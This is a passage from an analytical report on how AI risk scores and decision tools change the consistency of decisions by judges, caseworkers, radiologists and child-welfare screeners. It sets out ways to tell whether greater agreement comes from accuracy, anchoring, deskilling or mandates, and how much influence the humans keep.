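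Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating all these effects with a trial that randomly assigns some people to have the tool throughout and others never to have it. The rest start or stop using it on different dates. Such a trial needs many participants because it divides them among many schedules. The estimates also rely on the assumptions that the tool stays the same and that colleagues don't influence one another's decisions, which may be unrealistic in a hospital where doctors discuss difficult cases.

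The effect on skill was measured only for the first period after people lose the tool. If the hospital kept testing the same radiologists for several months, it could tell a brief lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill. That would help explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ.

A trial that switches the tool on and off from case to case, like the one in the Wisconsin bail court, can overstate the tool's benefit. The same people decide with and without the tool, so any loss of skill also affects the comparison cases. In the hospital example, regular users find 87% of tumours with the tool and 74% without it. The tool would seem to add 13 points, but its true benefit is 7, and the other 6 only make up for a loss it caused. Wang and Baiocchi note that the Wisconsin researchers found no effects of earlier cases on later ones, but that their test may have been too weak to detect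 them.

### What the spread shows without the tool

After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, the differences between judges grew again. Switching off an AI tool can reveal hidden differences in the same way, but it can also produce other patterns. Suppose four doctors with similar patients find more adenomas with AI, and their detection rates become more alike. The table shows those rates and three possible results when the hospital switches the AI off.

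| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Doctor D | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 34% | 32% | 28% | 26% | 30% | 3.2 points |
| With the AI | 37% | 36% | 36% | 35% | 36% | 0.7 points |
| AI off, old spread returns | 34% | 32% | 28% | 26% | 30% | 3.2 points |
| AI off, wider spread | 34% | 32% | 20% | 18% | 26% | 7.1 points |
| AI off, uniformly poor | 23% | 22% | 22% | 21% | 22% | 0.7 points |

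If the old spread returns, the AI masked the differences between the doctors without removing them. In this example their skill is also intact, because each doctor finds as many adenomas as before. The return of the old spread would be less reassuring in a court, because judges' average release rates can stay the same while they make more errors in individual cases.

A wider spread suggests that some people have lost more skill than others. Doctors C and D may have relied on the AI to find polyps, while A and B kept searching for themselves. The hospital could test this by checking how often each doctor had found polyps that the AI missed. New staff could also widen the spread if they had never learned to work without the AI, so the hospital should analyse them separately.

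If all four doctors do equally badly without the AI, the standard deviation stays at 0.7 points, the same as with it. A manager who looked only at the spread would conclude that the doctors no longer needed the AI to be consistent, even though they now find adenomas in 22% of patients instead of 36%. Deciders can also agree closely without the tool because they have all learned from it, in which case the average stays high. Selective outcomes make these two cases harder to tell apart in bail or lending. An agency could test its staff on old cases with known outcomes, but those would mostly involve people whom earlier deciders had released or given loans.

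## What do overrides reveal, and how are the tests combined?

Agencies that use an AI tool can usually count how often their staff override it, but the count does not show whether the overrides help. In studies of hiring managers and Swedish employment caseworkers, people who overrode a tool more often tended to get worse results. To find out why decisions have become more alike, researchers need to combine override records with other tests. Even then, they may not be able to tell anchoring from fear of blame.

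### Two agencies with 80 overrides each

Suppose child-welfare agencies A and B each decide which of 1,000 reports to investigate. Before adopting an AI tool, each made 150 mistakes. The tool now recommends investigating or closing each report, and 100 of its recommendations at each agency are wrong. The variance between screeners has fallen by the same amount at both. Each agency overrides 80 recommendations, 40 in each direction, so it investigates as many reports as the tool recommends.

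In agency A, 60 overrides correct a wrong recommendation and 20 reject a right one, so the tool's 100 mistakes become 100 − 60 + 20 = 60. In agency B, 8 overrides correct a wrong recommendation and 72 reject a right one, so the total becomes 100 − 8 + 72 = 164. The override value is −40 in agency A and +64 in agency B. Agency A makes far fewer mistakes than before it had the tool. Agency B makes 14 more than before, and would make 64 fewer than it does now if it never overrode the tool.

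Agency B's screeners choose their overrides no better than chance. One recommendation in ten is wrong, so anyone who overrode 80 at random would correct about 8. Overrides can do harm even when people choose them much better than chance. If agency B corrected 24 wrong recommendations, three times as many as chance, it would still overturn 56 right ones and make 132 mistakes, 32 more than if it had overridden nothing. When both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them correct wrong recommendations. That becomes harder as the tool improves, because there are fewer wrong recommendations to find.

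### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Real agencies rarely know which recommendations were wrong, so researchers often compare people who frequently override a tool with people who seldom do. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li made this comparison at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

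The test contained useful information. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and introducing the test increased how long new workers stayed by about 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant and left the higher-rated one unhired, then divided that number by the most such pairs the manager could have produced. A simple count of overrides would have been unfair to some managers, because one whose applicants are all green cannot overrule the test, and one with few green applicants may have to hire yellow ones.

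Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and a yellow. Three greens remain unhired, so there are three pairs in which she hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. The most she could have produced is 19, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or about 16%. The average in the study was 22%.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate but by about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

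Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which green applicants turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such refusals are less likely to explain the exceptions. Applicants were also not randomly assigned to managers, so some managers may have had unusually weak green applicants.

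As a further check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work later. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the six firms that provided data on it, so managers do not appear to have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. They conclude that managers overruled the test partly because of bias or mistakes, and not only because they had better information. Some exceptions may still have been good decisions.

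### Caseworkers and the wrong yardstick

In Sweden, chance largely determines which caseworker a newly unemployed person meets. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting, and the Public Employment Service then assigns a caseworker. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used these assignments to study 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. An algorithm predicts whether each person will find work within six months without help. It recommends independent job search for most people and a programme, such as coaching or training, for those with the poorest prospects. Caseworkers overrode its recommendation in 13.5% of cases.

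These overrides barely changed the share of independent searchers who found work. If caseworkers had followed every recommendation, 91% of people would have searched independently, and an estimated 56.6% of them would have found full-time work within six months. The caseworkers actually left 87.4% to search independently, and 56.5% of them found work. That share should have been higher, because sending more people to programmes should have left a more employable group searching independently.

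To compare caseworkers with the tool at the same decision rate, Rambjer used the method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed for bail judges. The employment rate among people whom caseworkers left to search independently was 1.3 percentage points lower than the tool would have achieved. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. Caseworkers overall still did about half a percentage point better than random assignment, according to Rambjer's table, although Rambjer writes at one point in the text that they did half a point worse.

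The comparison also depends on whether following the tool means following its recommendations or its original scores. The service varied its cutoffs by how long people had been unemployed, which made the recommendations less accurate than the scores. Only about 5% of caseworkers did better than the scores.

A caseworker could have a good reason to depart from this ranking, because the person most likely to stay unemployed may not be the one a programme helps most. Suppose a programme has one place left, and it would raise Anna's chance of finding work from 20% to 25% or Björn's from 50% to 70%. The tool would choose Anna because she is more likely to stay unemployed. A caseworker who chose Björn would look worse at identifying need, but the expected number of the two in work would be 0.90 instead of 0.75.

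Rambjer therefore also looked at employment among everyone the caseworkers saw, including people in programmes. People whose caseworkers overrode the tool more often had lower employment rates. Moving from no overrides to the average rate reduced full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months, the estimated effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Some programmes may also take longer than a year to help.

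The overrides did some good if judged by fairness between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a gap that Rambjer found too large for the difference in their job prospects. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, bringing the rates to 15.3% and 12.7%, mostly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. However, employment fell among Swedish-born people and did not measurably change among immigrants.

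An average can also combine good overrides with bad ones. When the tool recommended job-search coaching, caseworkers had to give a reason for choosing something else. Among jobseekers left to search independently because caseworkers considered them highly employable, the employment rate was 6.8 percentage points above what random assignment would have produced. Among those who had declined the coaching, it was 32 percentage points below. Caseworkers may have known something useful about the first group, but they seem to have just followed the wishes of the second.

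### Experienced and inexperienced screeners

Some people may follow a tool more closely because they have never done the job without it. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. The decisions of less experienced screeners matched the risk scores more closely than did those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. The senior screeners were also far more likely to order an investigation, even for similar reports with the same score.

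The inexperienced screeners might be anchoring on the score, or they might be right to rely on it because they know less. They might also be more afraid of defending an override to a supervisor. The senior screeners may be using valuable knowledge or following old habits. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whose overrides led to fewer mistakes.

Because of this difference, the office's decisions may also become more alike over time as new screeners replace retiring senior ones, even if nobody changes how they work. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high staff turnover to preserve the knowledge of people who worked without the tool.

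### Why the same person may override more

How often people override a tool can depend on how an agency uses it. Suppose a screener has time for ten extra investigations a week. If the tool flags ten reports that she would otherwise have closed, she can follow every recommendation. If managers lower the threshold for a high-risk warning and the tool flags 40 such reports, she has to override 30, even though she trusts it as much as before. A larger caseload could have the same effect by producing more warnings at the old threshold.

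Raji and Liu (2025) model this capacity limit in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They note that the evidence is mixed, because some researchers have found that people with limited resources rely too much on a tool instead of ignoring it. In another of their models, people follow the tool less after they see it make mistakes.

A third model concerns how often people see the tool. Suppose the chance that a judge follows a recommendation she disagrees with is 30% plus 40% times the share of her cases that come with a score. If a trial gives her a score in half of her cases, she will follow 50% of those recommendations. If the court then gives her a score in every case, she will follow 70%. If following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points, the trial will show a rise of 10 points, but full adoption will raise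 the rate by 14.

Raji and Liu tested their models with data from the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by simulating several judges who respond as the models describe. Changing how often each judge saw the tool changed the tool's estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for one group of defendants. The simulations show how misleading a trial could be if the models are right, but they are not evidence that real judges behave as the models describe.

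Override rates can be compared fairly only between agencies with similar thresholds and caseloads. Raji and Liu also recommend trials in which some judges have the tool for all their cases and others for none. Such a trial needs many judges, because with only a few, differences between the judges could look like effects of the tool.

### When records hide disagreement

People can disagree with a tool without overriding it if they can change the information it uses. Swedish caseworkers can update a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again, and about 5% of first-meeting runs changed the recommendation. Many of these changes probably came from honest corrections. But a caseworker who disliked a recommendation could also change an answer until the tool gave the one she wanted, and her decision would be recorded as adherence.

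Some tools require users to exercise judgement before they produce a score. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) examines a child-welfare risk assessment that includes subjective items, such as how well parents cooperate with the agency, and warns that such scores can offer "a veneer of standardization". Suppose one caseworker rates a mother as cooperative and a colleague rates her as hostile. They may receive different scores for the same family and so make different decisions, even with 100% adherence to the tool.

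Records of why caseworkers override a tool can also be incomplete. Swedish caseworkers had to explain overrides only when the tool recommended job-search coaching. That rule covered about 16% of the overrides that moved people between independent search and a programme, according to a calculation from Rambjer's figures.

High adherence can also make a tool look more influential than it is. The Swedish caseworkers agreed with the tool in 86.5% of cases, largely because both chose independent search for most people. At the tool's cutoff, the share of people recommended for independent search jumped from zero to about 95%, but the share whom caseworkers left to search independently did not jump. The recommendation therefore seems to have had no effect on caseworkers' decisions about people near the cutoff.

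A tool can be useful even if people don't follow its score more closely, so measuring adherence alone can miss its benefits. In the child-welfare trial by Grimon and Mills, teams with the tool did not investigate more high-scoring children, but hospital records show that they moved investigations away from children at lower risk of harm.

### Comparing the five explanations

Each explanation for a fall in variance predicts a different combination of results. The table shows what researchers should usually expect if one explanation accounts for most of the change.

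| Explanation | Errors at the same decision rate | When the score is wrong | Overrides | Timing | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Fall | Deciders correct mistakes they have the information to recognise | In both directions, mostly correcting wrong recommendations | After the score arrives, or as people learn to use it | As good as before, or better |
| Anchoring | Rise or fall, depending on the score | Deciders repeat mistakes they would have avoided alone | Too few in either direction, so recognisable errors remain | When deciders start seeing the score | About as good as before |
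| Defensive conformity | Rise or fall | Deciders follow the score against their own judgement | Mostly towards the choice that brings less blame, often with little benefit | Changes with outside scrutiny | Skill is about the same as before |
| Deskilling | May stay low while the tool works | Deciders repeat more of its mistakes than they once did | Become less helpful over time | Gradual | Worse than before, and worse than colleagues who never had the tool |
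| Mandate | Rise or fall, depending on the rule | Wrong recommendations stand unless the rule allows exceptions | Rare where the rule applies, so helpful ones disappear too | Sudden, when the rule starts | Old differences return once the rule also ends |

Agency A fits the first row well. Its screeners followed 98% of the right recommendations and only 40% of the wrong ones. Agency B's screeners followed 92% of both, and they made more mistakes than before. Better accuracy therefore can't be the main explanation at Agency B, but researchers would need the other columns to choose among the remaining four.

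### The order of the tests

An analyst should start with tests that use existing records, because these may make an expensive experiment unnecessary.

1. Check that the fall is real by following the same deciders on the same kinds of cases and removing the effects of chance. This needs the decider, date, case details and decision for every case, from before and after the tool arrived.
2. List the dates of any changes to the tool, its threshold, the rules, staffing and caseloads. This needs manuals, internal messages and software records.
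3. Compare errors at the same decision rate. This needs outcomes, a fair way of assigning cases, and scores for cases from before adoption, which the agency can calculate later.
4. Measure the value and direction of overrides, separately for experienced and inexperienced staff. This needs the recommendation that each person first saw, any later changes to the inputs, the final decision and the outcome.
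5. Examine cases in which the score was wrong. This needs a known software fault or test cases with reliable answers, as well as unaided decisions on similar cases.
6. Change who will review an override while leaving the score the same. This needs confidential estimates of risk as well as recorded decisions.
7. Test people without the tool. This needs their earlier unaided results and a comparison with colleagues who never had it.

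The rules are checked early because a mandate can distort the later tests. If staff need permission to override, a low override rate shows little about what they believe. However, comparing decisions before and after a rule change does not always isolate the rule's effect. In April 2023, the Swedish service both introduced a new algorithm and stopped requiring a committee's approval for certain overrides, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the two changes.

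The final test requires results from before the tool arrived, so an agency has to plan it before the other tests. It also needs to save the tool's original recommendations, starting on the first day, because later versions of the software may not reproduce them.

### Explanations that remain hard to separate

Anchoring and defensive conformity are the hardest pair to tell apart, because ordinary records don't show what people believed.

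Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, collected some of this missing evidence in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Their analysis covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers. Caseworkers first estimated how long each jobseeker would be unemployed, then saw an algorithm's prediction for a random half of them. The employment service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but the predictions led them to meet more often with people whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly. The effect was strongest when the caseworker had also expected those people to find work quickly.

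A change in beliefs does not easily explain this result, because without a prediction, caseworkers did not make more effort for people they expected to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner suggest that the prediction gave supervisors a standard for judging caseworkers. If someone with a short predicted spell stayed unemployed for longer, the caseworker could no longer blame a difficult case. But the experiment varied whether caseworkers saw a prediction, not whether supervisors could hold it against them, so the role of blame is an inference. The tool also didn't recommend an action, so there were no overrides that could have revealed the problem.

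Other pairs of explanations can also be hard to distinguish. Informal pressure from managers can look like either a mandate or fear of blame, and heavy reliance on an accurate score can be either anchoring or a sensible response to lost skill.

Several explanations can also be true in the same office. In Sweden, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to place someone in job-search coaching against the tool's recommendation, and Rambjer's data contain no such overrides. But caseworkers were free to override recommendations for intensive support, and they overrode more than 70% of them. In Allegheny County, a fall in variance could reflect both the near-mandate that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe for the highest-scoring reports and anchoring on the other reports. Researchers should therefore run the tests separately for different kinds of cases and staff.

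Even good data may not show what share of the fall each cause explains. Suppose the variance between judges is 4. A rule that halves each judge's personal lean would reduce it to 1, and so would a score to which every judge gives a weight of 0.5. If the court introduces both, the variance falls to 0.25. Each change alone would have reduced it by 3, but together they reduce it by only 3.75. Whichever came first would seem to explain 80% of the fall, and the other 20%.

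## Does less variance mean less human influence?

When variance between decision-makers falls, the decision in a case depends less on who handles it. Human involvement may still affect decisions a great deal, because decision-makers can all depart from a tool in the same way. In a study of children with brittle bones, radiologists agreed more closely once they had an AI tool, yet on average their final readings differed from the tool's in at least 16% of examinations.

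### Swapping one decider for another

Uniform decisions can seem to leave people with no influence. Suppose two judges used to disagree about 40 of every 100 defendants, and after their court adopts a score they disagree about none. If the court can swap the judges without changing any result, neither seems to contribute anything. The score is also the obvious source of the new agreement, since both judges began to receive it at the same time.

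This argument compares one judge with another, but to measure human influence, researchers have to compare the final decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. For example, a program might recommend penicillin for a patient whose allergy appears only in a handwritten letter, which the program can't read. Ten doctors who read the letter would all refuse to prescribe penicillin. Replacing one doctor with another wouldn't change the outcome, but without a doctor the patient would get the drug.

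The same can happen across a whole caseload. Suppose a tool recommends release for 700 of 1,000 defendants, and every judge detains the same 200 of those 700 but follows the tool in every other case. Each judge releases 50% of defendants, so the between-decider variance is zero, and any two judges agree on every case. Yet human influence is 20%, because the judges overrode the tool in 200 of the 1,000 cases.

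Variance can also remain when people add no judgement. Suppose five judges with the same tool override 0%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% of its recommendations, picking the cases at random. Their release rates range from 70% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. They override the tool in 5% of cases on average, but human influence is zero because the overrides involve no judgement. If 100 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the judges will average 140 mistakes per 1,000 cases.

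An organisation can reduce the variance without any tool, by having people decide in groups. In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their child-welfare trial, teams of about five workers discuss each report until they agree unanimously. If a team's lean is the average of five members' independent leans, the variance between teams is a fifth of the variance between individuals, for example 0.8 instead of 4, and people still make every decision.

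When a score does cause the fall in variance, the size of the fall exaggerates how much influence people have lost. In the model of judges who combine their own estimates with a score, a judge who gives the score a weight of *w* gives her own estimate a weight of 1 − *w*. The variance, however, shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of its old level. At a weight of 0.5, the variance falls by 75%, but her own estimate still counts for half. At 0.3, the variance falls by 51% and her estimate counts for 70%. The fall in variance is close to the loss of influence at very high weights. At 0.9, the variance falls by 99% and her estimate counts for 10%.

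Researchers can look for shared judgement by giving two deciders the same files. If each overrides 20% of recommendations at random, their overrides will overlap on about 40 of 1,000 files (20% × 20%). If they overlap on 150, the deciders probably have reasons in common. Those reasons may be bad, such as distrust of homeless defendants, so researchers still need the override value to find out whether the shared influence helps.

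### Radiologists who converged away from the tool

The brittle-bone study, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, shows that people's judgments can become more alike without people copying a tool. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read 107 examinations without AI and then, at least eight weeks later, read them again with it. The tool's developer had not trained it specifically on children with this condition. The radiologists agreed with each other much more closely the second time.

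The radiologists' accuracy rose. If they had converged by copying the AI, it would have fallen towards the AI's level, which was below their own. The radiologists' figures in the table are averages.

| Per examination | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (42 examinations without a fracture) | 18 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Missed (65 examinations with a fracture) | 9 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
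| Accuracy | 74.8% | 83.4% | 90.7% |

These figures set a minimum for the radiologists' influence. With the AI's help, they raised an average of 4.7 false alarms. Even if all of those repeated the AI's mistakes, the radiologists rejected an average of at least 13.3 of its 18 false alarms. By the same reasoning, they corrected an average of at least 3.7 of its 9 misses. On average, they therefore disagreed with the AI in at least 17 of the 107 examinations, or 16%, and these disagreements made the readings more accurate.

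In 86 instances, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. These opinions come from the first round, before the radiologists had seen the AI's output, so the disagreements were not overrides. The 76 cases show that the radiologists knew things the AI didn't. They don't show whether the radiologists kept their views once they saw its answer.

The count also leaves out 28 of the 80 individual fractures that the AI missed, because fewer than five radiologists had marked them when reading alone. These may be the most dangerous fractures for an AI to miss.

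The radiologists did defer to the AI on some fractures. Between the two rounds, the average radiologist withdrew about 16 correct findings that the AI had missed and about 9 that it had found. Given how many fractures the radiologists and the AI each found alone, she must have withdrawn at least 20% of her correct findings that the AI had missed and at most about 10% of those it had found. The AI's misses may explain the difference, but those fractures were probably fainter, so radiologists may already have been less sure of them. The share of individual fractures they found fell slightly, from 79.9% to 77.1%, though their verdicts on whole examinations improved.

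No comparison group read the images twice without AI, so some of the rise in agreement may have come from practice. The radiologists also knew that researchers were observing them, and less specialised doctors might have found it harder to reject the AI's false alarms.

### Using a score without following it more closely

In Grimon and Mills's trial, which covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022, teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions. An early version of the paper reported that teams with the tool investigated fewer high-risk families and more low-risk ones than teams without it. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn this finding as a "misleading statistical anomaly". It arose because they included 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not consult the tool. In the corrected analysis, investigation rates barely changed.

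The tool changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Grimon and Mills combined several kinds of hospital visit, such as those for injuries, into an index of harm. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams had decided not to investigate, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams lacked the tool and about 0.1 when they had it. Both groups of teams left a similar share of top-scoring children uninvestigated, so a count of adherence would have shown little difference, but teams with the tool were apparently better at recognising which of these children were safe. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the cases sent to them by teams with the tool, compared with 6% for teams without it.

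The evidence of benefit is encouraging but not conclusive. Across all the children, the harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant by the usual test. The 21% fall in injury admissions and the difference among top-scoring children both narrowly miss significance. One check suggests that seeing the score mattered. For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, teams tried to see a score while the system was temporarily unavailable, and those children fared about as well as the control group.

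Grimon and Mills estimated what the tool would have done alone by ranking the control group by score and supposing that the county had investigated the top 30%, the same share as the workers did. They could not observe how children would have fared under different decisions, so they assumed, in the tool's favour, that children whom only the workers chose to investigate would have come to no extra harm without a visit. Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone under plausible assumptions about how much an investigation helps, though the difference could be due to chance.

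The teams had good reason to depart from the score, because it ignored the new allegation. The tool used family history and similar records, so a child with no history could have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. Another child might have a high score because of a long history, even though the new report described nothing that legally counted as abuse or neglect. If every team handled such cases correctly, they would all depart from the score on the same children, and those departures would not show up in the variance between teams. Grimon and Mills did not measure that variance, and the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so the trial can't show whether the teams became more alike.

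Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a pattern closer to adherence. They randomly varied whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score for 4,752 child referrals. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. These supervisors seem to have moved towards the score, but doing so can be good judgement when the score is useful. How much influence they kept depends on how often they saw a high score and decided that the family did not need intervention.

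### Influence before the case arrives

People also shape decisions by designing the tool. They choose what it predicts, which facts it uses, where the threshold lies and when staff may override the tool. The first version of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool predicted both new reports about a child and removal from home. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions predicted only removal, because a high score for new reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A family with a hostile neighbour might face repeated reports even if the children were safe.

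A choice like this can change many decisions at once. Suppose a county can investigate 300 of every 1,000 reports. It ranks them by the chance of another report, then switches to ranking them by the chance of removal. The switch replaces 100 of the 300 families on the list with 100 others. If every screener follows the list, the variance between screeners is zero before and after the switch. But the designers have changed 200 decisions (100 families dropped and 100 added), as many as the judges changed when they all overrode the same 200 recommendations.

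People who made earlier decisions also have influence. The developers of the Colorado tool trained it to predict removal because removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. But removal is also a human decision, and the tool learned from about 500,000 records from 2010–2014. If workers in those years shared a habit of removing certain children too readily, the tool could pass it on to teams a decade later.

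One can object that the designer's influence is a poor substitute for the decision-maker's. A mother can tell a caseworker that her violent partner has moved out, but she can't tell the person who chose the tool's target years earlier. The designer doesn't know the family, may work for another organisation, and may never learn what happened to them. In Colorado, workers who followed the score mechanically would have given no weight to the new allegation, the only part of the file that explained why the family had come to the county's attention. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the tool alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than workers chose to open.

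A written rule has the advantage of being easier to examine than the private habits of 200 caseworkers. When Allegheny County decided that new reports were a misleading target, it could remove them from the model for everyone. Persuading each screener to stop worrying about repeated reports would have been much harder. The US Sentencing Commission had similar power when it wrote the federal sentencing guidelines. But a written rule only has this advantage if outsiders can see the design choices and somebody has the authority to change them.

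The objection is right that the designers hold the power. Measuring human influence as the difference between the final decisions and the tool's leaves them out, because their choices are already part of what the tool would do alone. An agency that has moved discretion from its caseworkers to its designers can truthfully say that people still shape its decisions, but those people don't see the cases.

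### When low variance is a warning

Low variance is more worrying when almost every decision matches the tool. If each decider follows 98% of recommendations, human influence can't exceed 2%, and any two deciders' rates on the same cases can differ by at most four percentage points. Near-total adherence therefore guarantees low variance, which may be why people treat low variance as a sign of near-total adherence. But variance can also be low when adherence is lower, as with the judges who had 80% adherence and no variance.

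Even deciders who almost always follow the tool may be reading the file and reaching the same view independently. To rule this out, an agency can check whether deciders correct the tool's mistakes and whether their decisions change when only the score changes. Suppose three offices each decide 1,000 cases with a tool that is wrong on 100, and each office has zero variance between deciders. Each office also decides 100 closed test cases in which researchers have replaced a correct score with a wrong one, although the file contains enough information to reveal the error.

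| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| Tool's mistakes followed (of 100) | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Test decisions changed by the wrong score (of 100) | 10 | 10 | 85 |

Office A's staff have plenty of influence and catch most of the tool's mistakes. Offices B and C look identical in their ordinary records, and both let through 90 mistakes. Office B's staff mostly make the same mistakes as the tool without relying on it, perhaps because both depend on the same incomplete files. They notice when the tool fails in a way the files can reveal. The agency should worry most about office C's staff, who miss those failures too.

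Measured human influence is no more than 2% in both B and C because it counts only the decisions that people changed. It doesn't measure how many they would change if the tool got worse. Wrong-score tests provide evidence about this that adherence and variance cannot.

The agency also needs to compare different decision-makers' answers on the same test files. If half of office C's staff caught the altered scores and the other half never did, the office average would hide that difference.
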